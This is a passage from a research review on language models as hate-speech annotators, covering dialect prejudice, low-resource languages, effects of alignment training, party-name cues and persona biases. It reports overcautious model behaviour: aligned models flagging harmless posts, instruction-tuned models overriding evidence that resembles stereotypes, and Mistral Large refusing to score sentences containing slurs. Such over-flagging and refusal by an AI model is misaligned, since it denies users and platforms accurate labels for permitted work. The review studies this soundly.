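This gap is much smaller than the one between 46.3% and 9.0% in the 2019 study, but the two gaps are not comparable. The 2019 figures are false positive rates on different tweets in each dialect, many containing profanity. Törnberg's pairs differ only in dialect, so they isolate its effect better. However, there are only 20 pairs, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically from a list, which may have made them denser than in real messages.

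People and models also reacted differently to information about dialect. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Some workers learned each tweet's likely dialect and read instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets was 42.5% without this information and 33.1% with it. When Okpala and Cheng added dialect information to models' prompts, the models put AAE tweets in negative categories more often.

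The workers may have used the information to reinterpret words they had first taken as insults. Some may just have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility the 2019 study raises. A model could also use dialect information to reinterpret a word. But if its training text associates the dialect with abuse, naming the dialect may only strengthen that association, so a remedy that works on human annotators can backfire on models.

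### Covert dialect prejudice

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what models associate with speakers of African American English (AAE). They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Each prompt quoted a tweet and ended with "tends to be", so that the model's next word would describe the person who said it. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word, first with the tweet in AAE and then in Standardized American English. For example, a tweet about waking from a bad dream included "they be feelin too real" in the first version and "they feel too real" in the second.

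They tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on about 2,000 such pairs and a second set of unpaired tweets. No prompt in this test mentioned race. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When other prompts named African Americans, its top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious".

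The researchers call the first kind of association covert and the second overt. They compared both with surveys, conducted from 1933 to 2012, of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans. The covert associations most resembled the 1933 answers, and the overt ones most resembled the 2012 answers. They attribute this to developers recognizing open racism and removing much of it through filtering and later training, but doing nothing comparable about prejudice against a dialect.

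Covert associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. Hofmann and colleagues did not ask for moderation labels, but a model that associates a dialect with rudeness and aggression is likely to judge posts in it more harshly, as Törnberg's models did.

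This also limits what a simple bias check can show. An auditor who asks a model about Black people, or swaps names in a post, may find little bias. In a separate test by Törnberg, models called the person in a short biography aggressive only 1.2 points more often when a typically Black name replaced a typically white one.

### Languages with little training text

Models have less text to learn from in some languages, so they may miss insults or local references. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on Bangla, a language with relatively little labeled data. They collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, divided equally among gender, religion, entertainment, politics and geopolitics. Three graduate students labeled each comment by majority vote as sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful.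 Half of the comments were not hateful.

The models chose from the same labels. Each prompt also gave the model an identity, such as "female", "Muslim" or "journalist", and the researchers repeated the task with the opposite, such as "not female". They measured agreement with the students' labels and the share of labels that changed between the two identities. These are the results for six of the models:

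| Model | Kappa with human labels, as "female" | Labels changed, "female" vs. "not female" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.75 | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.69 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59 | 21.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

Llama 3.2 almost never changed its answer when the identity changed, but it agreed with people barely more often than chance, so stable labels can still be bad. Model size was a poor guide to quality, since Llama 3.1 did almost as well as a model about nine times as large. Small differences in kappa deserve little weight because the paper reports some values inconsistently. Its text gives GPT-4o Mini a kappa of 0.42 with the identity "politician", while its table gives 0.60.

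GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted the most, changing 31.5% of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist". Some of that may be general instability, because its labels also varied a lot with the wording of the instructions. Hasan and colleagues count any change as bias. That makes sense if the model is supposed to apply a rule, but not if the goal is to record how different people react.

The researchers attribute the models' difficulties to biased training data and poor generalization in languages like Bangla. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not compare these results with results on the same comments in English or from models trained on more Bangla. The labels also caused some of the difficulty, since accuracy improved when the researchers reduced the number of options, most of all when they dropped "offensive", which overlaps with several others. The models were also fairly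 old, from early 2025 or before.

### Definitions learned before the guideline

Casanova and colleagues tested whether the ideas of "toxic" and "hateful" that models learn in training affect their labels. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and measured how similar the answers were to the definitions in six datasets. On a given dataset, models whose answers were closer to its definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41).

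The researchers also checked whether models did well because they had memorized the posts. They gave each model the first 40% of a post and compared its continuation with the original. After adjusting for differences between datasets, they found no positive relationship between how well models reproduced posts and how accurate they were.

Giving a model the right definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Added definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when the prompt gave only the name of the task. They corrected 20.8% of the errors in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

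Some of these persistent errors may be mistakes in the datasets. For example, one of the datasets was the 2017 collection, where a model that repeatedly labeled the boycott tweet as not hate speech would be marked wrong. A definition borrowed from a dataset of comments on Fox News produced slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), which may mean that annotators did not follow their guidelines exactly.

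The study cannot show when the models acquired their definitions, because all nine had already been through alignment training. Casanova and colleagues also warn that a model's concept may lean toward the majority's interpretation, and so would carry a human bias even though no annotator's background was involved.

### Inherited bias or uneven coverage?

Pretraining text contains many human judgments about content, such as replies that call a post racist and moderators' explanations of why they removed something. It probably also includes published hate speech datasets, many of which are free to download with their labels. A model may therefore have learned from the answers of the annotators it is supposed to replace. The memorization test does not rule this out, because it measured whether models could reproduce the posts, not their labels.

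A model could flag too much African American English (AAE) because it learned people's contempt for the dialect, or because its training data had too few ordinary examples for it to understand the dialect. If the problem were a lack of understanding, models that handle AAE better should be less prejudiced against its speakers, whereas learned contempt gives no reason to expect this.

Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes, including versions of the same model trained on the same data. Larger models were better at predicting African American English (AAE) text but had stronger covert stereotypes. The researchers also found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against all nonstandard English adequately explained the results. Poor understanding of AAE therefore cannot fully explain the prejudice, and its resemblance to stereotypes from 1933 suggests that models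 inherited at least part of it from people.

Uneven coverage may still be part of the explanation, because coverage can be skewed as well as thin, and a larger model may learn the skew more thoroughly. Profanity in song lyrics could teach a model to associate AAE with aggression even if no writer looked down on the dialect. Lyrics are a less likely source for "ignorant" or "lazy", which were among the most common answers in the 1933 survey.

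The other dialect studies cannot establish whether a model's bias comes from inherited contempt for the dialect or from unfamiliarity with it. Okpala and Cheng and Törnberg show that the bias exists, but either cause could produce the same labels. The emotion study found that models resemble outside annotators, who may themselves be prejudiced against the dialect or just not know it well. *Data Caricatures* shows that AAE is both rare and distorted in the training text. It also shows that the two causes overlap, since people's judgments about which words to ban from a collection create gaps in its coverage.

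The evidence that models inherit bias from their training data is more direct for politics than for dialect. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that models have political leanings that reinforce the polarization in their pretraining text, and that these leanings carry over into hate speech predictions. Researchers could test dialect similarly by training otherwise identical models on collections that differ only in how much everyday African American English they contain, or only in how much mockery of it, and then comparing the models' labels.

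## What does alignment training change in a model's labels?

Researchers could measure how alignment training changes labels by having one base model label the same posts before and after that training. Few studies of moderation have done this. Most compare finished products from different developers, which differ in pretraining, alignment and much else, so the comparisons can show that labels differ but not which stage of training is responsible.

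### How later training can reach a label

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer "Is this post hateful?" instead of continuing the text with another question. Preference learning then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Safety rules affect both steps, because people use them to decide which answers to write and which to prefer.

This training can affect moderation labels even if little of it concerns moderation. The model may flag posts more readily if raters preferred answers that objected to insults, but it may be less likely to label someone's post hateful if raters marked down answers that said harsh things about people.

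A standard result about preference learning makes this more exact. Developers usually reward preferred answers but penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. For a yes-or-no label, the ideal outcome of that trade-off is:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{hateful})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{not})} = \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{hateful})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{not})} + \frac{r(\text{hateful}) - r(\text{not})}{\beta}$$

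Here $r$ is the reward for giving that answer about the post, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave "hateful" a probability of 30%. If the last term is 1, the probability rises to 54%, making "hateful" the more likely label.

Real training only approximates this formula, but the last term can change labels in several ways:

- If it is the same for every post, the model's threshold for flagging moves.
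- If it is larger for posts that mention certain groups, the model becomes more cautious about those groups.
- If it grows with the model's original lean, close calls become near-certainties.
- If the rewards follow a company's content policy, the labels will tend to follow that policy too.

### The threshold for flagging

An aligned model can catch more hate than its base model because it labels content as hate at a lower threshold or because it distinguishes hate from other content more accurately. A lower threshold alone would also produce more false alarms, while better accuracy could reduce both false alarms and missed hate, so a comparison has to count both.

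*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) counted both kinds of error for three instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct. The models labeled tweets for six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and stance on abortion, and the paper checked their labels against existing human labels. Each task had four versions of the prompt, which made 72 combinations of model, task and prompt.

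The table gives the error rates under the plainest prompt. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, use signal detection theory to separate a labeler's judgment from its threshold:

$$d' = z(1-m) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(1-m) + z(f)]$$

Here $m$ is the share of harmful tweets the model missed, $f$ is the share of harmless tweets it flagged, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates harmful from harmless tweets better. A lower $c$ means it flags more readily, and the two error rates are equal when $c$ is zero.

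| Task and model | Missed | False alarms | Separation ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Hate speech: Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| Offensive: Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Offensive: Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Offensive: Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 1.55 | 0.14 |

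The models separated the tweets about equally well and differed mostly in their thresholds for flagging them. The thresholds also depended on the task. Mistral flagged most harmless tweets as hate speech but missed nearly a third of offensive tweets. Some of this difference between tasks may come from the human labels, because a model with a fixed threshold looks more lenient when it is compared with stricter annotators.

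Zephyr labeled 43% of the 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human annotators, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed about 68 of the 215 tweets that humans had labeled hateful and wrongly flagged about 68 others. The errors would not cancel in a collection where hate speech is rarer. If 5% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label about 26% of posts as hateful and Mistral about 62%.

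Kotte warns that the three models differ in base model, data and training recipe, so the audit cannot show that alignment caused their opposite errors. However, two of them, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, build on Mistral's 7B base model, Zephyr on an early version and Mistral-Instruct on a later one. They probably share much of their pretraining, so the training that followed is a plausible reason for the gap between their thresholds, although the comparison is still not controlled.

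### Caution about particular words and groups

To show that alignment made a model more cautious about one group, researchers would need pairs of posts that differ only in the group they mention. The difference in labels within these pairs would have to be larger after alignment than before.

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of such caution. It tested LLaMA-2 (the chat version), Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility indirectly. On two of the three datasets, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral flagged many harmless statements, including the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home". On one dataset, Mixtral's recall (the share of hateful statements it caught) was 20 to 50 percentage points above its precision (the share of flagged statements that were hateful).

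The models did not over-flag in the same way on the third dataset, where harmless statements might mention a group such as Muslims or touch on a sensitive matter, but did not do both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitive groups and topics triggered the false alarms. However, they did not compare the models with their base versions, and word associations from pretraining could produce the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed slightly more than it over-flagged, so even at the time, not all aligned models had this problem.

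*The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training, though it covers question answering rather than moderation. It examines whether models reject a conclusion that resembles a stereotype even when the text supports it. For example, if a passage states that the older of two colleagues could not open an app, a model makes this error when it answers that "it is impossible to tell" who had trouble with the app.

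The benchmark contains 2,032 pairs, each made up of a stereotype-related question and a contrasting version. It measures how often a model gets the stereotype-related question wrong but the contrasting version right. Across the 25 models tested, including recent ones, this rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%. Human participants never made the error. Adding safety-related cues made the error much more common among the models.

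Deng and colleagues also examined the internal computation of models with downloadable weights. They found that the last stages suppressed the answer that the text supported. A comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions suggests that this suppression emerged after instruction training. If it also happens in moderation, a model might flag a factual report about a minority group because the report resembles a stereotype, but they did not test that.

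### Does preference training remove dialect prejudice?

Alignment training may also leave existing associations in place. Hofmann and colleagues suspected that developers' efforts had removed much open racism but not covert dialect prejudice. They could study only finished models, whereas Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained their own in *Aligning to What?*, which makes the 2025 results better evidence about cause.

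They started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and trained it on preference data about helpful and harmless answers, using three different methods. They then repeated Hofmann and colleagues' test, comparing the probability of various traits after text in African American English (AAE) and after text in Standard American English (SAE). For a trait $t$, $n$ pairs of texts with the same meaning, and a given prompt format, the score is:

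$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{AAE text}_i)}{p(t \mid \text{SAE text}_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with speakers of AAE. Before alignment training, Llama 3 associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with AAE, and neutral traits with SAE. The pattern was much the same after training with each method.

Direct preference optimization, one of the methods, raised the scores by 0.175 on average, so the typical trait became about 19% more probable after AAE text relative to SAE text. But such a rise applies to favorable and unfavorable traits alike, so it doesn't remove a stereotype. When the researchers first trained the model on 100,000 examples of instructions and answers, preference training raised the scores by only 0.053. They suggest that instruction tuning makes existing biases harder to change.

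Barnhart and colleagues also tried a different base model, longer training, other preference datasets and about 75,000 training examples translated into AAE, but the covert pattern largely persisted. Overt associations, measured by naming racial groups in the prompt, seemed easier to change, although the measurements were noisy. Meta's own aligned version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closest to treating favorable and unfavorable traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them with SAE.

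These results make it unsafe to assume that ordinary harmlessness training will correct a model's tendency to flag AAE. But they don't show that training can't fix dialect prejudice. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the main preference data was not designed to counter dialect bias. The experiments also measured how models describe speakers, not how they label posts.

### Party names

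A model's labels may also depend on who is speaking. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated a 2018 experiment in which ten people labeled 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The 2018 researchers had removed the original party names and then randomly added one of four party names, or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party.

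Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave every version to two OpenAI models and two Llama models. Compared with no party name, "Greens" raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and "Social Democrats" raised it by 6.7. "Freedom Party" raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The models also judged statements attributed to the center-right People's Party more negatively. The human annotators had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, though that experiment was smaller and could have missed weaker effects.

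The effect remained when the prompt told the models to ignore the party. On a second set of 200 statements, mostly about less divisive subjects, the choice of party made no systematic difference. The models apparently relied on party names where they strongly associated each party with a particular view.

Whether this is a bias depends on the task. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean helping them or expelling them, and the speaker's party is good evidence of which. But if the rule is to judge only the words, using the party name is a mistake. A moderation model could make the same mistake if it saw an author's politics in their profile.

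Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect to pretraining text, in which party names appear alongside the parties' usual positions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. All the models had been through alignment training, which could have strengthened or weakened those associations.

### Certainty

Some of the models' reactions to party names were more uniform than people's. When "Social Democrats" was added to statements that GPT-4o had labeled neutral without a party name, it relabeled 18% of them as positive and none as negative. Human annotators changed similar shares of their neutral labels to positive and to negative.

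Labels alone can exaggerate a model's certainty. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer almost every time, so a label with a 60% probability would look much like one with 99%. To show that alignment concentrates probability, a study would have to find that, on posts where the base model's probability was split between labels, the aligned model's probabilities were closer to 0 or 1 without a matching gain in accuracy.

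Zhang and colleagues recorded the probabilities models gave their chosen labels. For LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, these tended to be high, often above 0.9 even on datasets where the models made many mistakes. Mixtral's were lower. Overconfidence was common but not universal, and its source is unclear without the base versions for comparison.

A model's stated confidence is not much help. When Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions from other datasets, the labels changed but the stated confidence stayed about the same.

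In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety alignment, at detecting hate speech. The aligned models' labels shifted less when the prompt gave the model a political persona, which can be an advantage when the task is to apply one rule.

### Developers' policies

Developers also decide which groups to protect and whether a slur in a friendly sentence counts as hate. A researcher could isolate the effect of these decisions by training copies of one base model under different written policies. The copies' labels should then differ mainly on posts that the policies treat differently.

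Comparing finished products gives only indirect evidence of how alignment training changes a model's labels. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems: four general language models, dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. They built nearly a million hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with the same insults and calls to action, so each group appeared in 7,668 sentences. They gave no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each system's default.

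These are average scores, from 0 to 1, for identical hateful sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's moderation tool scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as those about "woke people". That would fit a policy that protects religion but not political views. GPT-4o, from the same company, showed a much smaller gap, so the gap may depend on a product's purpose as well as its developer.

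Each system has its own cutoff, so the scores don't translate directly into removals. Mistral's tool flagged sentences scoring above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. For the general language models, the cutoff between "not hateful" and "hateful" also varied with the group targeted. For example, Mistral Large's cutoff was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians.

The systems disagreed most clearly about slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. A platform using Claude would probably remove some posts like the boycott tweet, while one using OpenAI's tool might leave up a slur that its rules ban in any context.

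Mistral's moderation tool also scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's high scores as false positives. But a platform may reasonably ban praise for the Klan, in which case OpenAI's low scores would be the mistake.

Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, probably because of a safeguard from its training. A platform that ignored such refusals would have no labels for some of the posts it most needs to judge.

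The developers have not disclosed how they trained these systems, so the disagreement could come from policy, pretraining data, the design of the scoring scale or a mixture. The sentences were also artificial. The study establishes that the choice of system matters, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to alignment.

### Does alignment make models flag too much?

Alignment training does not reliably make models over-flag content, although it may do so in some. Several aligned models err mostly in that direction, including Mistral-Instruct and Qwen on hate speech and the LLaMA-2 chat model on implicit hate. But Zephyr missed almost three quarters of offensive tweets, and systems from different developers label the same sentences very differently.

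Evidence from prompt wording also counts against the simple idea that more caution leads to more flagging. When Kotte added wording about safety, fairness and avoiding harm to the prompt, all three models labeled a smaller share of tweets as hate speech (Mistral's fell from 75.2% to 70.0%). The mention of fairness may have reduced flagging, though.

Caution could also make labels milder. In the abortion task, the human labels marked 67.5% of the 280 tweets as opposing abortion, while Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9% that way and Zephyr labeled 27.9%. The models put too many tweets in the neutral category. They underestimated opposition under all four prompts, by 13.6 to 42.5 percentage points. Kotte calls this neutrality bias, and it would fit training that rewards balanced answers on politics. However, a model would also choose "neutral" if it missed opposition that a tweet only implied.

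No prompt solved these problems for every model. Letting the models reason before answering reduced Zephyr's miss rate on hate speech from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly increased the rates for Mistral and Qwen.

A less aligned model is not necessarily a better labeler. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that the heavily aligned models were right 69.0% of the time by a strict measure, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. In a 2025 version of the paper, they had reported 78.7% for the aligned models and credited safety alignment for those models' resistance to personas. In the published version, they no longer credit safety alignment alone, because the models also differed in other ways.

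The studies that come closest to isolating the effect of training did not measure false alarms in moderation. Deng and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that instruction training can make a model override evidence, and Barnhart and colleagues' experiments show that preference training can leave covert associations largely intact. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to find out whose judgments the models reproduce. Most of the other models discussed here date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different thresholds.

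Even matched base and aligned models are hard to compare fairly, because a base model may not answer a plain question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested both types at detecting harmful replies, using prompts optimized for each. This is a sensible way to measure what each type can do, but any difference in their labels could then come from the prompts. To isolate alignment's effect on the labeling threshold, researchers could give both models the same definition and worked examples, then compare the probabilities they assign to the two possible labels for each post.

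## Do people and models show the same biases on the same posts?

Two studies have compared people's and models' biases on the same posts, using the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where Black annotators were more sensitive to attacks on Black people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, told a model to answer as each of the human annotators and found that its biases rarely matched theirs. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested models without personas. These models flagged content more readily than the typical person but were less ready to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for genocide.

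### The corpus

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure hatefulness on a continuous scale. They collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. Workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each labeled 26 comments for $7. The researchers estimated that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so they used preliminary classifiers to select more comments that were likely to be hateful or supportive. The share of hate speech in the corpus therefore doesn't show how common it is on these platforms.

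The ten questions about each comment range from whether it is disrespectful to whether it "calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people". One is whether the comment contains hate speech, defined as hostile and malicious language aimed at people because of innate characteristics, "especially when the group is unnecessarily labeled".

Kennedy and colleagues had about four workers rate each comment, except for 70 reference comments that each received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. They chose these 70 as clear examples of each level, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from this set, so the researchers could compare workers who otherwise saw different comments.

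The full corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes quality checks that removed workers who answered erratically or too quickly, among others. This left 39,565 comments and 8,472 annotators. For the public version, Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists the same number of comments but 7,912 annotators.

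The models in the two studies got the same comments as the workers but not quite the same task. Kennedy and colleagues underlined known slurs for the workers, who could point at a word to see which group it might insult. Workers who thought a comment wasn't about any group skipped most of the questions. Neither study marked slurs in its prompt, and Sachdeva and Boudol told the models to answer every question.

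### Measuring the direction and frequency of bias

Giorgi and colleagues used the reduced corpus, which has 135,556 answers to the hate speech question. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unclear". The researchers compared annotators who shared an attribute, such as being Christian, with everyone else who had labeled the same comments. For each pair of annotators, one from each side, they recorded whether the group member's label was more hateful, less hateful or the same. They then calculated the intensity of the bias, $I$, and its prevalence, $P$:

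$$I = \frac{H - L}{H + L}, \qquad P = \frac{H + L}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the number of pairs in which the group member's label was higher (more hateful), $L$ is the number in which it was lower, and $N$ is the total number of pairs, including those in which the labels agreed.

Suppose Christians and other annotators form 100 pairs and disagree in 40 of them. Then $P$ is 40 / 100 = 0.4. If the Christian's label is higher in 30 of those 40 pairs and lower in the other 10, $I$ is (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5.

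Intensity can be misleading on its own. If only two of the 100 pairs disagreed and the Christian's label was higher in both, $I$ would be 1, its maximum, even though the difference would hardly affect the dataset. Multiplying $I$ by $P$ gives the net share of pairs in which the group's label is higher. This is 20% in the original example and 2% in this one.

Giorgi and colleagues write that groups "overestimate" or "underestimate" hate, but their measures only compare groups with each other and don't show who is right.

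### Group differences among people

The researchers first tested whether annotators are more sensitive to attacks on their own group, defined by age, gender, race, religion or sexuality. Of 29 groups, 16 labeled such attacks significantly differently from everyone else, with ten giving higher labels and six giving lower ones. The lean toward higher labels is slight, since 16 coin tosses would produce ten or more heads about 23% of the time.

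Most of these differences were mild, with $I$ between −0.25 and 0.25. The larger ones involved transgender people, seniors and Mormons. Disagreement was also frequent for transgender annotators and targets, with $P$ above 0.4. The result for seniors may be less reliable, because annotators agreed less about whether a comment targeted an age group than about any other kind of target, according to Sachdeva and colleagues' description of the corpus.

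Sachdeva and colleagues found clearer in-group sensitivity in the same corpus when they studied annotators' race, but they used all ten questions and adjusted for how hateful each comment was. Using only the hate speech question can hide differences, as it did with the comment about women and humor.

Giorgi and colleagues then looked at every combination of an annotator's attribute and a target's attribute, such as young adults labeling comments about immigrants. People showed a significant difference in 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%). In most of these, the two sides agreed moderately well, and neither gave consistently much higher ratings.

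Age made a marked difference. Teenagers and young adults generally rated comments as less hateful than other annotators did, while middle-aged people and seniors rated them as more hateful. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people are used to the toxic language of social media and react to it less, but the corpus has no record of how much abuse the annotators had read. The generations might also differ in which words they consider insulting.

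Some of these patterns may not hold in other datasets. In the study of sexist tweets, age had no significant effect and less educated annotators flagged fewer tweets, whereas in this corpus high school graduates tended to rate comments as more hateful than other annotators did.

Giorgi and colleagues also conclude that people tend to underestimate hate toward migrant workers and transgender people. Their method cannot establish this. If all annotators rated attacks on migrant workers too low by the same amount, they would agree with each other and the method would detect no bias.

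### The same test with personas

To see whether a model would show the same biases, Giorgi and colleagues had Solar, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, label the corpus in the role of each human annotator. For every human label, they gave Solar the comment and that annotator's gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income, politics and age. They then calculated $I$ and $P$ from Solar's labels in the same way as before.

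The personas showed a significant difference in 65 of the 1,950 combinations, or 3.3%, compared with 46% for people. Some of these differences were very lopsided. For example, on comments about men, straight personas disagreed with other personas in 26% of pairs, with an intensity of −0.91, meaning the straight persona gave the lower label in about 95% of the disagreements. Gay and bisexual personas gave the higher label about as often when they disagreed with others. These two results largely reflect the same disagreements, because 85% of the annotators were straight and most of the others were gay or bisexual.

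In 36 combinations, both people and personas showed a significant difference. Across these, the correlation between the intensity of people's biases and that of the personas' biases was −0.105. With only 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.42 and 0.23, which rules out a close match but not a weak one. The other three models tested, Llama 3, Phi-3 and Starling, gave similar results, with correlations from −0.137 to 0.108.

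The overlap was also close to what chance would produce. People showed a difference in 46% of all combinations, so 65 combinations picked at random would include about 30 of theirs, compared with the 36 observed. In one striking match, men rated hate toward gay people higher than other annotators did ($I$ = 0.74), and so did male personas ($I$ = 0.89).

Prevalence matched better, with a correlation of 0.49. Combinations that often divided people also tended to divide the personas. This may be because comments about some targets are harder for anyone to judge.

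### Limits of the persona test

The models may have been too weak for this test. All four were small, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters, and dated from 2024 or earlier. Without personas, their accuracy in labeling comments ranged from 57% to 75%, with Solar at 66%. A model that misjudges a third of the comments is unlikely to reproduce subtle differences between groups of people.

The personas also had little effect on the labels. The researchers checked this on 11,810 comments that had divided the human annotators, where a change of persona should matter most. Solar was the most responsive of the four models, but it still gave mostly the same labels with a persona as without one, with a kappa of 0.72. For the other three, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Shorter prompts made Solar even less responsive. The models therefore showed few persona biases partly because the prompting failed, which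 fits other research that casts doubt on how well models play personas.

The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the model to count slurs and derogatory language toward anyone as hate speech. A rule like that leaves less room for a persona's opinion, just as detailed criteria left less room for workers' opinions in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that stronger models might do better, as might models trained on a group's answers instead of prompted with a persona.

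A less obvious problem is that the published procedure counts every pair of annotators who labeled the same comment. A comment with four labels has 6 pairs, but one with 600 labels has 179,700, so a single reference comment can count as much as almost 30,000 ordinary ones.

The paper's figures suggest that this happened. It reports an average of about 3.5 labels per comment with a standard deviation of 27, which implies roughly 14.6 million pairs. If ordinary comments had four labels each, they could supply fewer than 240,000 of those pairs, or under 2%. The results for people may therefore mostly describe reactions to about 70 comments. The researchers had picked these as clear examples, so the comments probably leave less room for disagreement than the borderline posts that moderators argue about.

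This does not explain the gap between 900 and 65, because Giorgi and colleagues applied the same calculation to people and personas. But it makes the list of biased groups less trustworthy, since a result about one target could depend on a few heavily labeled comments. Giving every comment the same weight would show which differences hold across the corpus.

### Placing models on the human scale

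Sachdeva and Boudol studied how readily models flag content when they aren't told whom to imitate. They had nine models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, answer all ten questions about the 70 reference comments and about a larger set of 5,990 comments. At least four people had labeled each comment in the larger set, and at least 75% of them had agreed on a single target.

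The analysis uses the Rasch model, which researchers had already used to measure in-group sensitivity in this corpus. The log odds of choosing an answer over the next milder one equal the post's score minus the sum of the item (question) difficulty, the rater's severity and the step threshold for that answer. Lowering a rater's severity by 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

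How much a rater's severity affects the final label depends on the question. For example, a comment with a score of 1 is hate speech by Hugging Face's rough cutoff of 0.5. Kennedy and colleagues estimated a difficulty of 0.86 for the hate speech question and 3.11 for the genocide question. If, for simplicity, we treat both as yes-or-no questions with a step threshold of zero, a rater with a severity of zero would call the comment hate speech with a probability of 53% and genocidal with a probability of 11%. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the probabilities would be 65% and 17%. The odds grow by the same factor in both cases, but the probability changes most when it starts near 50%.

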